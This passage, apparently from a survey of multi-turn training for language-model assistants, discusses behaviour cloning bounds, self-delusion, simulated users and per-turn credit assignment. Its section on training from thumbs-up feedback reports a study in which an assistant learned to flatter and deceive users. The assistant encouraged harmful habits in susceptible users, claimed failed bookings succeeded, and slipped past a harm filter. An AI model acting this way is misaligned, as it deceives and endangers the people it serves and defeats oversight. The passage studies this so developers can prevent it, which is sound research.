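where R is the largest reward per turn. In a ten-turn conversation, an error on the first turn therefore counts ten times as much as one on the last. Fine-tuning the simulator fixed the problem in this experiment. The fine-tuning data came from a much larger model playing the user, so the result doesn't show that the simulator behaved like a person.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of dialogue, trained Llama-3-8B on its own conversations with a simulated user. The method's advantage over DPO was greatest in longer conversations, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate. But the method also scored responses by how the conversation ended, which could account for part of the gain.

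Prepared data can also help with long conversations. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that adding a ready-made set of multi-turn conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B raised its performance at every turn and reduced the decline over longer conversations. In the test, a stronger model wrote the assistant's earlier turns, which made the comparison fairer but meant that the models never had to recover from their own mistakes. The result therefore leaves open whether a fixed dataset can teach a model to do so.

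### The case for cloning

For more than a decade, many researchers took the T² bound as proof that cloning was inferior in principle. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it need not be. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual SFT loss, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

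8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible reward for the whole task, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose between, n is the number of transcripts and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of turns, T, does not appear in the bound. Mia gives one final rating between 0 and 1, so R = 1 however long the conversation lasts. With 1,000 possible policies and 1,000 transcripts, the assistant would lose at most 0.085 of the rating, with 95% confidence, whether the conversation has ten turns or a hundred. If every turn earns a separate reward, R and the bound both grow in proportion to T, rather than T².

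The proof counts a whole conversation as an error if the model and the expert would differ on any turn. Until they first differ, they are in the same conversation, so it doesn't matter which of them is speaking. Moving from the expert's situations to the model's therefore adds no factor of T. Because the SFT loss adds up the log probabilities of all the expert's turns, reducing the loss makes the model more likely to match the whole conversation.

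This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per turn as given. The new proof instead bounds the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a conversation, and that bound depends on the number of transcripts, not their length. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no online method, including DAgger, can do better than cloning across all problems of this kind.

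The conditions matter a great deal for language models:

- **The learner must be able to represent the expert.** A small model trained on a much larger one's transcripts, or on those of a skilled person, may be unable to do this.
- **The same parameters must serve every turn.** Language models meet this condition.
- **The expert must always act the same way in the same situation.** If the expert's choices vary and every turn earns a reward, the number of transcripts needed can grow with T² after all, though in the worst case this is also true of online methods.

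The paper's experiments illustrate the first condition. Longer tasks did not increase the shortfall of a simulated walker or an Atari player that learned by cloning. But the shortfall did grow with sequence length for a language model that learned to close nested brackets in the right order, apparently because the rule becomes more complex as sequences get longer. Conversations may be more like the bracket task, because a good reply can depend on everything said before it.

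Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compared what a learner achieves when it cannot represent the expert with the best it could have achieved given its limits. For next-word prediction, the gap widens as sequences get longer, and they prove that any objective of the same style has a penalty factor that grows at least in proportion to the length. Compounding errors are therefore much more of a concern for a developer who wants a small assistant to copy a much better one than for a developer whose model could match the expert exactly.

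Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which interaction has a large advantage. The expert's first step is very hard to copy, but a mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can skip copying the first step and learn the correction, while cloning has to learn the first step. Judging when a colleague's news is private could be similar, because the cues are subtle, but once Tom has complained, it is fairly clear that the assistant should apologise and withdraw the message.

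The theorem guarantees that a model with enough transcripts will seldom provoke the complaint. A developer might also want a guarantee about how the model will answer it, which the theorem doesn't provide. Mia might write the update herself and come to the assistant only after Tom has complained, and the assistant would then need to know how to respond, however carefully it behaves.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

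A learner also can't represent an expert who knows something the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this causes a separate problem that more data will not solve.

In the earlier scripts, Tom has agreed to the announcement in half of the scenarios, and only the scriptwriter knows which. Suppose the assistant in the scripts writes the update in 90% of the scenarios where Tom has agreed and in 10% of those where he hasn't. The update is then good evidence that Tom agreed, and a model that has learned to predict these scripts well will assign a 90% probability to his agreement after seeing the update in the conversation.

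That inference is correct when the scriptwriter chose the action. When the model itself wrote the update, it did so without knowing anything about Tom, so the probability should still be 50%. Now suppose Mia mentions that Tom has seemed annoyed all morning, which happens in 20% of cases if he agreed and 60% if he didn't. The two ways of treating the update then give opposite answers:

| | Calculation | Probability that Tom agreed |
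|---|---|---|
| The update counts as evidence | (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) | 75% |
| The update does not count | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) | 25% |

The model would reassure Mia that Tom had probably agreed, based only on its own unfounded action. Ortega and colleagues call such errors *self-delusions*. The model should instead treat its own action as an *intervention*, written do(action) in causal inference, which affects what comes later but gives no information about what came before.

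They illustrate the effect with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator isn't told which machine is best. If it treats its own choices as evidence, choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, over any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Losing on it multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so choosing a machine and losing doubles the odds that it is the best. In two of the three runs they print, this imitator settled on the wrong machine, while the imitator that treated its choices as interventions found the best one in all three.

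The same difficulty can arise in language modelling, because people write text with intentions and knowledge that the text doesn't reveal. Ortega and colleagues support this with exact calculations on small problems and an imagined dialogue. They did not measure the effect in a trained language model, and they expect it to be negligible where the conversation gives strong evidence about what the writer knew or intended.

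Models that choose actions by predicting which ones precede a good outcome can fail in a related way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes data in which a few agents act optimally and most act badly. If most recorded assistants ask Mia about consent and then handle her irritation clumsily, asking will predict a poor outcome, even though an assistant that would handle her irritation well should ask.

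Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* as a remedy for self-delusion. The learner predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action and adds it to the conversation. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on how much probability the learner gave to the expert's action. The learner also gets ordinary training in predicting what other people say. Over many conversations, it learns that its own updates aren't correlated with Tom's agreement, so it stops treating them as evidence.

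This needs the same access to an expert as DAgger, but for a different reason. DAgger compensates for imperfect copying, so its advantage shrinks as the copy improves, but self-delusion remains however large the model and dataset become. Recorded transcripts can't correct it, because when the learner picks an action that the expert didn't, the recording doesn't show what follows. Another transcript that starts with the learner's action doesn't help either, because Tom may have agreed in that one.

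A developer can still avoid the problem by changing the transcripts. If the prompt states whether Tom has agreed, the model has no hidden fact to get wrong. Alternatively, the recorded assistant can act only on what the trained model will also see, so its actions carry no extra information about Tom. Two separate agents with private information meet this second condition automatically, so their advantage over a single scriptwriter extends to later turns.

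### Learning to find out from recorded examples

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered Ortega and colleagues' argument with experiments. They reasoned that transcripts can show an expert who starts without knowing a hidden fact, finds it out and then acts on it. A learner that copies this procedure can use it in situations the transcripts never covered.

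In the first experiment, five variables affected one another in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert changed each variable in turn, observed what happened and used the results to maximise a chosen target variable. A small network then learned to imitate the expert. In its training data, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. The researchers tested it on patterns in which D was the main influence on E. The network found this link through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

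The network could also adapt its experiments. When a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, the network learned to test only those five, including in combinations missing from its training data.

In a harder task, the fact was better hidden. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these attributes mattered, and the network wasn't told which. It earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in that attribute, and it could first alter objects to test each possibility. The network learned much better if it also had to predict written explanations, such as a statement that the object was correct because of its shape. Explanations helped even when the data was ambiguous. When every rewarded object was unique in all three attributes, networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape.

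The researchers then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three respects could count. Chinchilla could then solve episodes where the third counted, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

So passive data was enough when it showed someone experimenting and the learner could experiment during testing. The harder tasks also required explanations. Asking about Tom's consent is this kind of experiment. A dataset in which the assistant regularly asks, says why, and follows the answer could teach it to ask the same question about a colleague's pregnancy or pay, even if no transcript mentioned them.

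Lampinen and colleagues expect models trained through interaction to develop more robust strategies than models trained passively, and note that learning from good examples is hard without some correction of bad behaviour. In their tasks, a badly chosen experiment did no lasting damage, but if the assistant sends the update to find out whether Tom minds, it learns the answer too late.

### What a dataset's makers would have to foresee

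A developer who anticipates Tom's complaint can prepare for it without a simulation by writing transcripts in which the assistant sends the update, Tom complains, and the assistant apologises, withdraws the message and asks him what colleagues may know. Masking the assistant's first turn, as Lauffer and colleagues did with the student's turns, keeps the model from learning to send the update. If people break a norm in a few familiar ways, a modest number of such transcripts might be enough.

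Other mistakes are hard to guess but easy to find by running the initial model. A fixed dataset can cover these situations too, because a developer can finish gathering corrections like those Lauffer and colleagues collected before training starts. Training on them then needs no further interaction.

Mistakes that appear only after training has changed the model are the hardest to prepare for. An assistant that has learned to ask about consent might start asking in every message, until Mia loses patience and stops answering. The expert would not have provoked this, and neither would the initial model, which usually didn't ask at all. A dataset can't include every possible conversation. If the assistant has three options at each turn and the other person has three replies, ten turns produce about 3.5 billion conversations. Many of these call for the same response, so the dataset needs to cover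 only the types of trouble that matter. But its makers have to guess which types the trained model will get into, and running that model is the most reliable way to find out.

They also have to decide what Tom says when he complains. A simulated Tom can react to what the assistant just did, but if he forgives too easily, the assistant learns that the disclosure hardly mattered. In that case, Wang and colleagues' editing results suggest that a fixed set of realistic complaints would be better training material.

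## Repeated training on a simulated partner's reactions

A developer can run the trained model to find its new mistakes, train on those conversations, and repeat this for many rounds. Each round's data then depends on how earlier rounds changed the model. The simulated partner stays the same but the assistant keeps changing, so the last conversations may be very different from the first. If interaction adds anything that a well-made dataset can't, repeated rounds are a good place to look for it.

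### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

In the clearest case, repeated rounds taught a well-behaved assistant to manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if companies trained chatbots on their users' ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users in four kinds of environment:

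| Environment | Situation | Turns | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs | 1 | To encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | 2 | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, decides, and reports back | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
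| Politics | A user asks a politically loaded question | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the assistant never met the same one twice. Each round had five steps:

1. The current assistant held one conversation from each of 160 openings per environment.
2. A model playing the user rated every reply from 1 to 10. This was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or GPT-4o-mini in the advice environment.
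3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. The researchers split these conversations into single replies, each with the conversation before it, and made one training pass over them with KTO.
5. The changed assistant began the next round.

*KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is a preference method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, rather than from pairs. Training makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely. The method suits feedback such as a "thumbs up", which users usually give after seeing only one response.

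Before training, the assistant's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some bad replies in the advice environment and a tendency to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained assistant called the plan clever and told her how to avoid notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

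### How the assistant found the susceptible users

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of therapy user. Most gave high ratings when the assistant discouraged a user's harmful habit, and a minority gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. The assistant could see notes on each user's character, which implied that users in the minority were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

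The selection step may help explain how so few users could have such an effect. Suppose a cautious assistant holds 1,000 conversations, 20 of them with susceptible users, who are the only ones to dislike caution. If the developer picks the worst-rated sixteenth from all users together, those roughly 62 conversations include all 20, so 2% of the users supply about a third of the thumbs down.

The assistant could also learn to identify susceptible users from notes that didn't describe them as gullible. In a version where half the users were susceptible, their notes mentioned something red, such as a lucky armband, and the other users' notes mentioned something blue. The assistant learned this cue faster than the one about gullibility.

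In another version, both groups of users opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by talking to them. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Here the partner's replies mattered as well as its ratings, because the assistant could use the replies to tell which kind of user it was talking to.

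### Ordinary updates and a behaviour nobody wrote

Every round in this experiment was ordinary preference training on a file of labelled text. The same-form sense of "reduces" therefore holds for each round, and the replay experiment described earlier suggests that the same-replay sense would hold too if the files were saved and used in order. KTO was not essential, since the researchers got similar results in early runs with plain SFT on each round's best-rated conversations, though more slowly and less reliably.

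Two of the four environments, therapy talk and politics, involved hardly any interaction. The assistant normally gave one reply and the simulated user rated it. A reward model does the same thing in standard online training, so any scorer that gave the same ratings could have replaced the simulated user.

However, no one wrote an example of an assistant helping a pharmacist to steal. Repeated rounds of training produced that behaviour, starting from a model that would hardly ever have shown it. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant's replies to Mia follow a bell curve in how strongly they reassure her that nobody will mind the announcement, and she always prefers more reassurance. The best-rated sixteenth of the replies then averages about 2 standard deviations above the mean. If SFT moves the mean to that point and leaves the spread unchanged, three rounds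 move it by almost 6 standard deviations. The first model would have written a reply at least that reassuring about once in 500 million tries.

A single round of 480 conversations would not get nearly as far as three rounds of 160, because the most reassuring of 480 replies from the first model would be only about 3 standard deviations above its mean. In practice, training on selected replies also tends to make replies less varied, which slows the process.

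Attempts to filter the data partly support this account. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, which often reduced the harm. But in therapy and political conversations, the assistant could still learn to behave harmfully throughout, even though the filter left only borderline conversations that it classified as harmless. Someone who inspected a single round's data might therefore find nothing alarming.

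In the booking environment, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about the booking. The assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip, and the filter was worse at detecting this. The researchers had told the filter that users could not see the error and that hiding it counted as deception.

The experiment lacks a one-round control. The researchers could have sampled as many conversations from the original assistant as the whole run used, had the same simulated users rate them, and run KTO on this fixed dataset for the same number of updates. If the resulting assistant were just as harmful, the original assistant's conversations would have been enough to teach the behaviour without later rounds. If it were much less harmful, the additional harm in the original run would have come from sampling the model again as it changed.

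Williams and colleagues don't report such a control. They show how the behaviour changed from round to round, which fits either outcome because more rounds also mean more updates. With KTO, the control could go either way, since a loss that makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely can move a model's behaviour beyond its examples. Plain SFT pulls the model towards the replies in its training data, so the early SFT runs are better evidence that fresh conversations were needed, but the paper describes them only briefly and gives no figures.

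The same-result sense is awkward to apply here, because a developer who wanted a manipulative assistant could write the transcripts and train on them. A more useful question is whether someone with the first dataset could have predicted the last model. They could probably have predicted the direction of change, since the first ratings would already favour the more encouraging replies, but the advice on hiding a theft would have been much harder to predict.

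### What the researchers wrote into the partner

The researchers wrote the preferences that rewarded the harmful replies, though not the replies themselves. They told the model that rated therapy replies that, for example, a susceptible user with a spending problem would like the chatbot to approve of overspending. In the booking environment, their instructions described a user who doesn't like errors, and they told the assistant that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. Anyone who had read these prompts could have guessed much of what the assistant would learn.

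The advice environment was the only one in which the assistant's words had a consequence beyond the conversation. A model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the harmful action, and the program used that probability to decide the outcome at random. Users who went ahead reported a good experience, which tended to raise their later ratings. The assistant therefore learned that persuading people to start smoking or gambling led to higher ratings, a link built into the simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

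Repeated training helps a model find whatever the simulated partner rewards, so a flaw in the partner, such as forgiving too easily, becomes more serious.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long conversations. The researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, but it became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

### A stronger model as the training partner

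If the partner matters this much, replacing it while keeping everything else the same should change the trained assistant. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *UserRL* with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They built eight environments, including one for planning a trip around a user's unstated preferences and one for guessing what the user has in mind. A language model wrote the user's replies, while fixed rules tracked progress on the task. They trained with GRPO on five environments and tested on all eight.

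The assistants usually trained with Qwen3-32B as their partner. With GPT-4o instead, they generally did better and improved slightly faster. The researchers say the likely reason is that GPT-4o also played the user in the tests.

Assistants trained with the cheaper, weaker partner still did well when GPT-4o played the user. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score across the environments rose from 0.29 before training to 0.53, above the 0.44 that GPT-4o scored as the assistant. The researchers take this as evidence that the training transfers to a stronger partner. However, all these assistants had begun with SFT on conversations in which GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user, so their training had already included GPT-4o's way of playing a user.

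A small side experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* shows another difficulty with comparing partners. The researchers trained one assistant with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the tasks, each assistant outscored the other with the partner it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

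### Partners that imitate real users

The most careful comparison changes only the partner and then tests the assistants with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in conversations of up to five turns. The partner supplied only the user's messages, and two other models scored each conversation. All the partners were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

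- The simplest had instructions to play a user with a given goal. The prompt came from CollabLLM, an earlier method for training collaborative assistants.
- The second began with a real user's opening message and role-played the rest.
- The third also had a personality, such as impatience, drawn from a list.
- The last had learned from the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models, through SFT on what people actually wrote next.

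The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulated partner to react to its answers. It answered at each point in recorded WildChat conversations, and the same two models scored each answer. This was still online RL on the assistant's own responses.

All the assistants were tested on WildBench, in which a model writes the next response in a real conversation and the response is checked against a list of requirements. In a separate study, 283 people held writing conversations of at least five turns, choosing between the responses of two assistants at each turn.

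| Training | WildBench requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played user, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-played user, real opening, varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| User simulator fine-tuned on real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
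| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | not tested |

Training an assistant with the simplest role-played user brought no detectable benefit when it talked with people. Its score with that role-played user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but it scored 72.9 when the fine-tuned simulator played the user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-played user, although it had never practised with one. Suh and colleagues conclude that the first assistant had adapted to a narrow, cooperative kind of conversation.

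Using a larger model improved fine-tuned simulators but did not significantly improve role-played partners. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%. This is probably because a larger model learns real users' behaviour more accurately from the same recordings, whereas a larger role-player mostly writes more fluently.

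The last row of the table supports the deflationary argument. Training on recorded conversations beat training with every role-played user and roughly matched training with the fine-tuned simulator of the same 14-billion-parameter size. The information about real users came from WildChat in both of the more successful conditions, so the fine-tuned simulator turned a fixed dataset into reactions.

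But WildBench has the same format as training on recordings, and a single response can't show whether an assistant steers a conversation well. In full conversations with five different simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator outscored the one trained on recordings with every user, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. That test, however, favours the simulator-trained assistant, because it had trained on whole conversations. The study with people could have settled the comparison, but it left out the assistant trained on recordings.

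Suh and colleagues also point out a weakness of any long run of repeated training. Their simulator was fine-tuned on people's responses to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, its replies become unlike the ones those people saw, so the simulator's predictions of how they would react may be wrong. The assistant may then learn to exploit these errors. One possible remedy is to start from a real conversation and simulate only a turn or two, but this would miss benefits that take longer to appear. Another is to periodically collect new human conversations and retrain the simulator on them, as DAgger does with an expert's corrections.

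### Partners that are harder to help

Language models that play users tend to be clear, patient and cooperative, because their developers trained them to be helpful. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier this makes the assistant's job. On a customer-service test, a GPT-5.5 assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with real users and 82% to 84% with three leading commercial models playing the user.

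Their own simulator, MIMESIS, has 9 billion parameters and learned from human conversations in three stages. It first learned to predict users' messages. It then trained on conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, it trained with RL, receiving rewards for showing 13 realistic habits at suitable moments, such as changing the requirements step by step or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

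The researchers then froze the simulator and used the same method to train one assistant with it and another with GPT-5.5 in the *UserRL* environments. They tested both assistants with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. This avoided the bias in the GPT-4o comparison, which favoured the assistant that had trained with the examiner. The assistant trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine users, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. But all nine were simulated, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

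MIMESIS also writes a private thought before each message, and Phan and colleagues used these thoughts in training. Another model read the thought and the simulated user's next message, then wrote a short note on how the assistant's last reply could have been better. As in self-distillation, a copy of the assistant that had read the note rescored the original reply, and an extra loss gave more weight to the words that the note made more probable. This raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1. The thoughts gave the assistant more detailed feedback than a final score would, but they affected its parameters only through weights between 0 and 1 on its own words, as in weighted SFT.

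Difficulty alone does not make a partner useful, as the main experiments in *Not Every User Says It All* show. The researchers replaced some of a cooperative user's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. They then trained assistants with GRPO on either complete or damaged replies and tested them on both. The figures are for an assistant with 4 billion parameters and show the share of tasks completed:

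| Test | Replies in training | Complete replies in the test | About 40% of sentences missing in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Retail service | About 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| Travel and restaurant booking | Complete | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Travel and restaurant booking | About 40% missing | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Practice with damaged replies did not make the assistant better at handling them. The practice did help with a method that gave credit to individual turns, so part of the problem may be that GRPO spreads one reward over a whole conversation.

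The damaged user also differs from a difficult person in that it has no indication that anything went missing, and the damage is random, whatever the assistant does. A person who withholds information may share it when asked tactfully, and an assistant can learn from that reaction.

Simulated users are sometimes harder to work with than people. When Qian and colleagues had people replace GPT-4o as the user in two guessing games, their assistants did better. In the game where the assistant guesses what the user has in mind, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. GPT-4o had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated partner just by making it less cooperative, and needs to know how people behave in the particular task.

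## Assigning credit for an outcome to separate turns

Training changes individual turns, but what matters is often how the whole conversation ends. Even with a realistic partner, a good ending doesn't show the developer which turns produced it. A third reply to the deflationary argument starts from this problem. Ordinary examples and preference labels apply to one response at a time, and on this view, only a finished conversation can show which responses deserve credit.

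In the running example, a policy gradient on Mia's immediate ratings makes the assistant less likely to ask about Tom's consent (a gradient of −0.08). Using the final ratings, which average 0.84 when the assistant asks and 0.15 when it writes the update, makes it more likely to ask (+0.11).

### Four ways to divide the credit

The simplest method gives every turn the same reward, based on how the conversation ended. *EIBench* (2026), which combines a test of how models treat upset users with a training method, argues that a single final reward doesn't distinguish turns that help the user from turns that make things worse in the same conversation.

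In the running example, the starting assistant's final ratings average 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.15 ≈ 0.29. Suppose a conversation's credit is its final rating minus this average. If the assistant writes the update and then repairs the harm, the rating is 0.5, so both turns receive +0.21 and become more likely. If the assistant asks and Mia leaves anyway, the question receives −0.09.

These errors cancel out over many conversations. The update receives +0.21 in the 30% of cases where the repair works and −0.29 in the other 70%, which averages −0.14, so the assistant eventually learns to avoid it if training samples enough conversations.

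*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this noise can weaken training on simulated emotional-support conversations. After each reply, a judge estimated how much closer the user had come to feeling supported. When GRPO treated the total improvement as one reward for the whole conversation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of such conversations rose from 15.7 to 28.2. When each turn instead received credit for its own improvement and for later improvement, the score reached 58.2. Both versions used the same judge and the same number of rollouts.

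In a second method, a judge, usually another language model, scores each turn separately. This takes little compute, but a judge that sees only the conversation so far may make Mia's mistake and give the update a higher score.

A third method trains a *value function*, a model that predicts the final rating from an unfinished conversation. A turn's credit is how much the prediction changes from before the turn to after it. A perfect value function would predict 0.29 before the assistant's first response, then either 0.84 after the question or 0.15 after the update.

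| Conversation | Shared credit for every turn | Value-based credit for the first response | Value-based credit for the repair attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks; Mia accepts | +0.71 | +0.55 | – |
| Asks; Mia leaves | −0.09 | +0.55 | – |
| Writes the update; the repair works | +0.21 | −0.14 | +0.35 |
| Writes the update; the repair fails | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.15 |

The question now gets the same credit whether or not Mia leaves, because the rest of the result depends on her. The successful repair gets credit, and the update that made it necessary loses some. However, a real value function has to learn these predictions from noisy conversations, and its errors carry over into the credit assigned to each turn.

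The fourth method returns to the point where the assistant responded, runs the conversation forward several times from each candidate response, and averages the final ratings. With one continuation each, the update would wrongly score higher than the question 6% of the time (when Mia leaves and the repair works, 0.2 × 0.3). With three continuations each, the error rate falls to 0.4%, but judging a single pair takes six simulated conversations. Repeating this at every turn of every branch soon becomes impossible. Zhang and colleagues point out that conversations diverge from the first turn, so comparing responses in identical situations throughout would need a tree of continuations that grows exponentially with conversation length.

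### Simulated futures in CollabLLM

The best-known use of simulated continuations for training assistants comes from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. They argue that rewards for single responses teach models to answer a vague request immediately when a question would have led to a better result. Their *multiturn-aware reward* (MR) for a response m is

MR(m | h, g) = the average of R*(h + m + f | g) over simulated futures f

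Here h is the conversation up to the response, g is the user's goal, and f is what the user and the assistant go on to write. The function R* scores the extended conversation t = h + m + f:

R*(t | g) ≈ S(result, reference) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J(t)

S measures success at the task. The second term penalises long conversations by at most 1. J is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for qualities such as engagement. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes.

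Running every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so a *window*, w, limits the number of future turns simulated. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues used a window of two turns and three continuations per response. A window of two would include Tom's complaint in the running example, which comes straight after the update. If Tom didn't see the update until a dozen messages later, the complaint would fall outside the window and the update would keep its high rating.

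One of their examples closely resembles Mia's request. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without saying how to treat punctuation or common words. One response guesses and writes the program, and the other asks the user. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the guess higher. Scoring only the task result gave both responses zero, because the guess was wrong and the question contained no program. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, especially with windows of two or three turns.

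Wu and colleagues then trained models for document editing, comparing rewards that used simulated windows of one, two and three turns with three rewards that scored only the immediate response. One of these three used the full formula with a window of zero, so it differed from the rewards with simulated windows only in leaving out the future. The models trained with simulated futures produced better documents, needed less text and were more interactive. Longer windows generally helped, but the researchers chose two turns to limit computation. This supports the third reply, since simulating the future improved the reward even when the scoring formula stayed the same.

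### Four models trained with the same simulator

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. For the two offline versions, they generated conversations in advance, sampled several responses at each turn and ranked them by MR. SFT used the best response, and DPO used pairs of better and worse ones. For the two online versions, they computed MR during training, and the model being trained took part in the simulated futures.

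BLEU is again the similarity to a target text, and interactivity is another model's rating out of 100.

| Training | Documents, BLEU | Documents, interactivity | Programming, tests passed | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 46 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| None, but prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 62 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
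| SFT, then online PPO | 38.5 | 78 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 92 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

An online model has the highest score in every column, but each online model started from a trained offline one. PPO added five passes through the data after SFT, and online DPO added one after offline DPO, so the gains may come partly from extra training. A fair control would have trained the offline models for longer on their original data.

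Some of the differences are also small. On the 200-problem mathematics test, online DPO solved two more problems than offline DPO, and PPO solved one fewer than the SFT model it started from. In document editing, online DPO gained 4.6 BLEU points and 46 interactivity points over the untrained model, but offline DPO had already gained 4.2 and 36. PPO's gain of 3.3 BLEU points over SFT is the best evidence in these results that online training added something.

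On a separate test of question answering, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training. But it also asked more questions when it didn't need to, and answered directly in 72% of the clear cases, down from 90%.

In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The study compared it with untrained models, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated futures rather than other features of the training. Suh and colleagues' assistant, trained with CollabLLM's user prompt, had no detectable benefit for people.

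Wu and colleagues make the stronger theoretical claim that simulating alternative futures measures what a response causes, while methods that learn from the rewards of completed conversations are "correlational". The distinction matters for recorded conversations in which the speaker knew something the visible conversation doesn't show, such as whether Tom had agreed. It matters much less when the model samples its own responses, because chance alone then decides, given the visible conversation, whether the assistant asks or writes the update. As in a randomised experiment, comparing the average final ratings also measures the effect of each response. Simulated futures make the estimate less noisy because they compare responses from the same point.

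### Reading credit from the simulated user's state

A simulation can sometimes assign credit to a turn without looking ahead to later turns, because the program that runs the user can keep track of the user's state. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for users who don't yet know what they want. Its simulated user has a tree of wishes, from general to specific. A user who wants a poem with an animal may discover, on reading a draft about a dog, that the animal should be a pet, and later that it should be a cat. The user can't ask for a cat before making that discovery.

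The reward for each response is the number of new wishes it discovers, minus a penalty of up to 1 for excessive length. The discovery rewards add up to the total number of wishes discovered in the conversation, so the method divides the outcome exactly among the turns. But a response gets no credit for helping a later response discover a wish.

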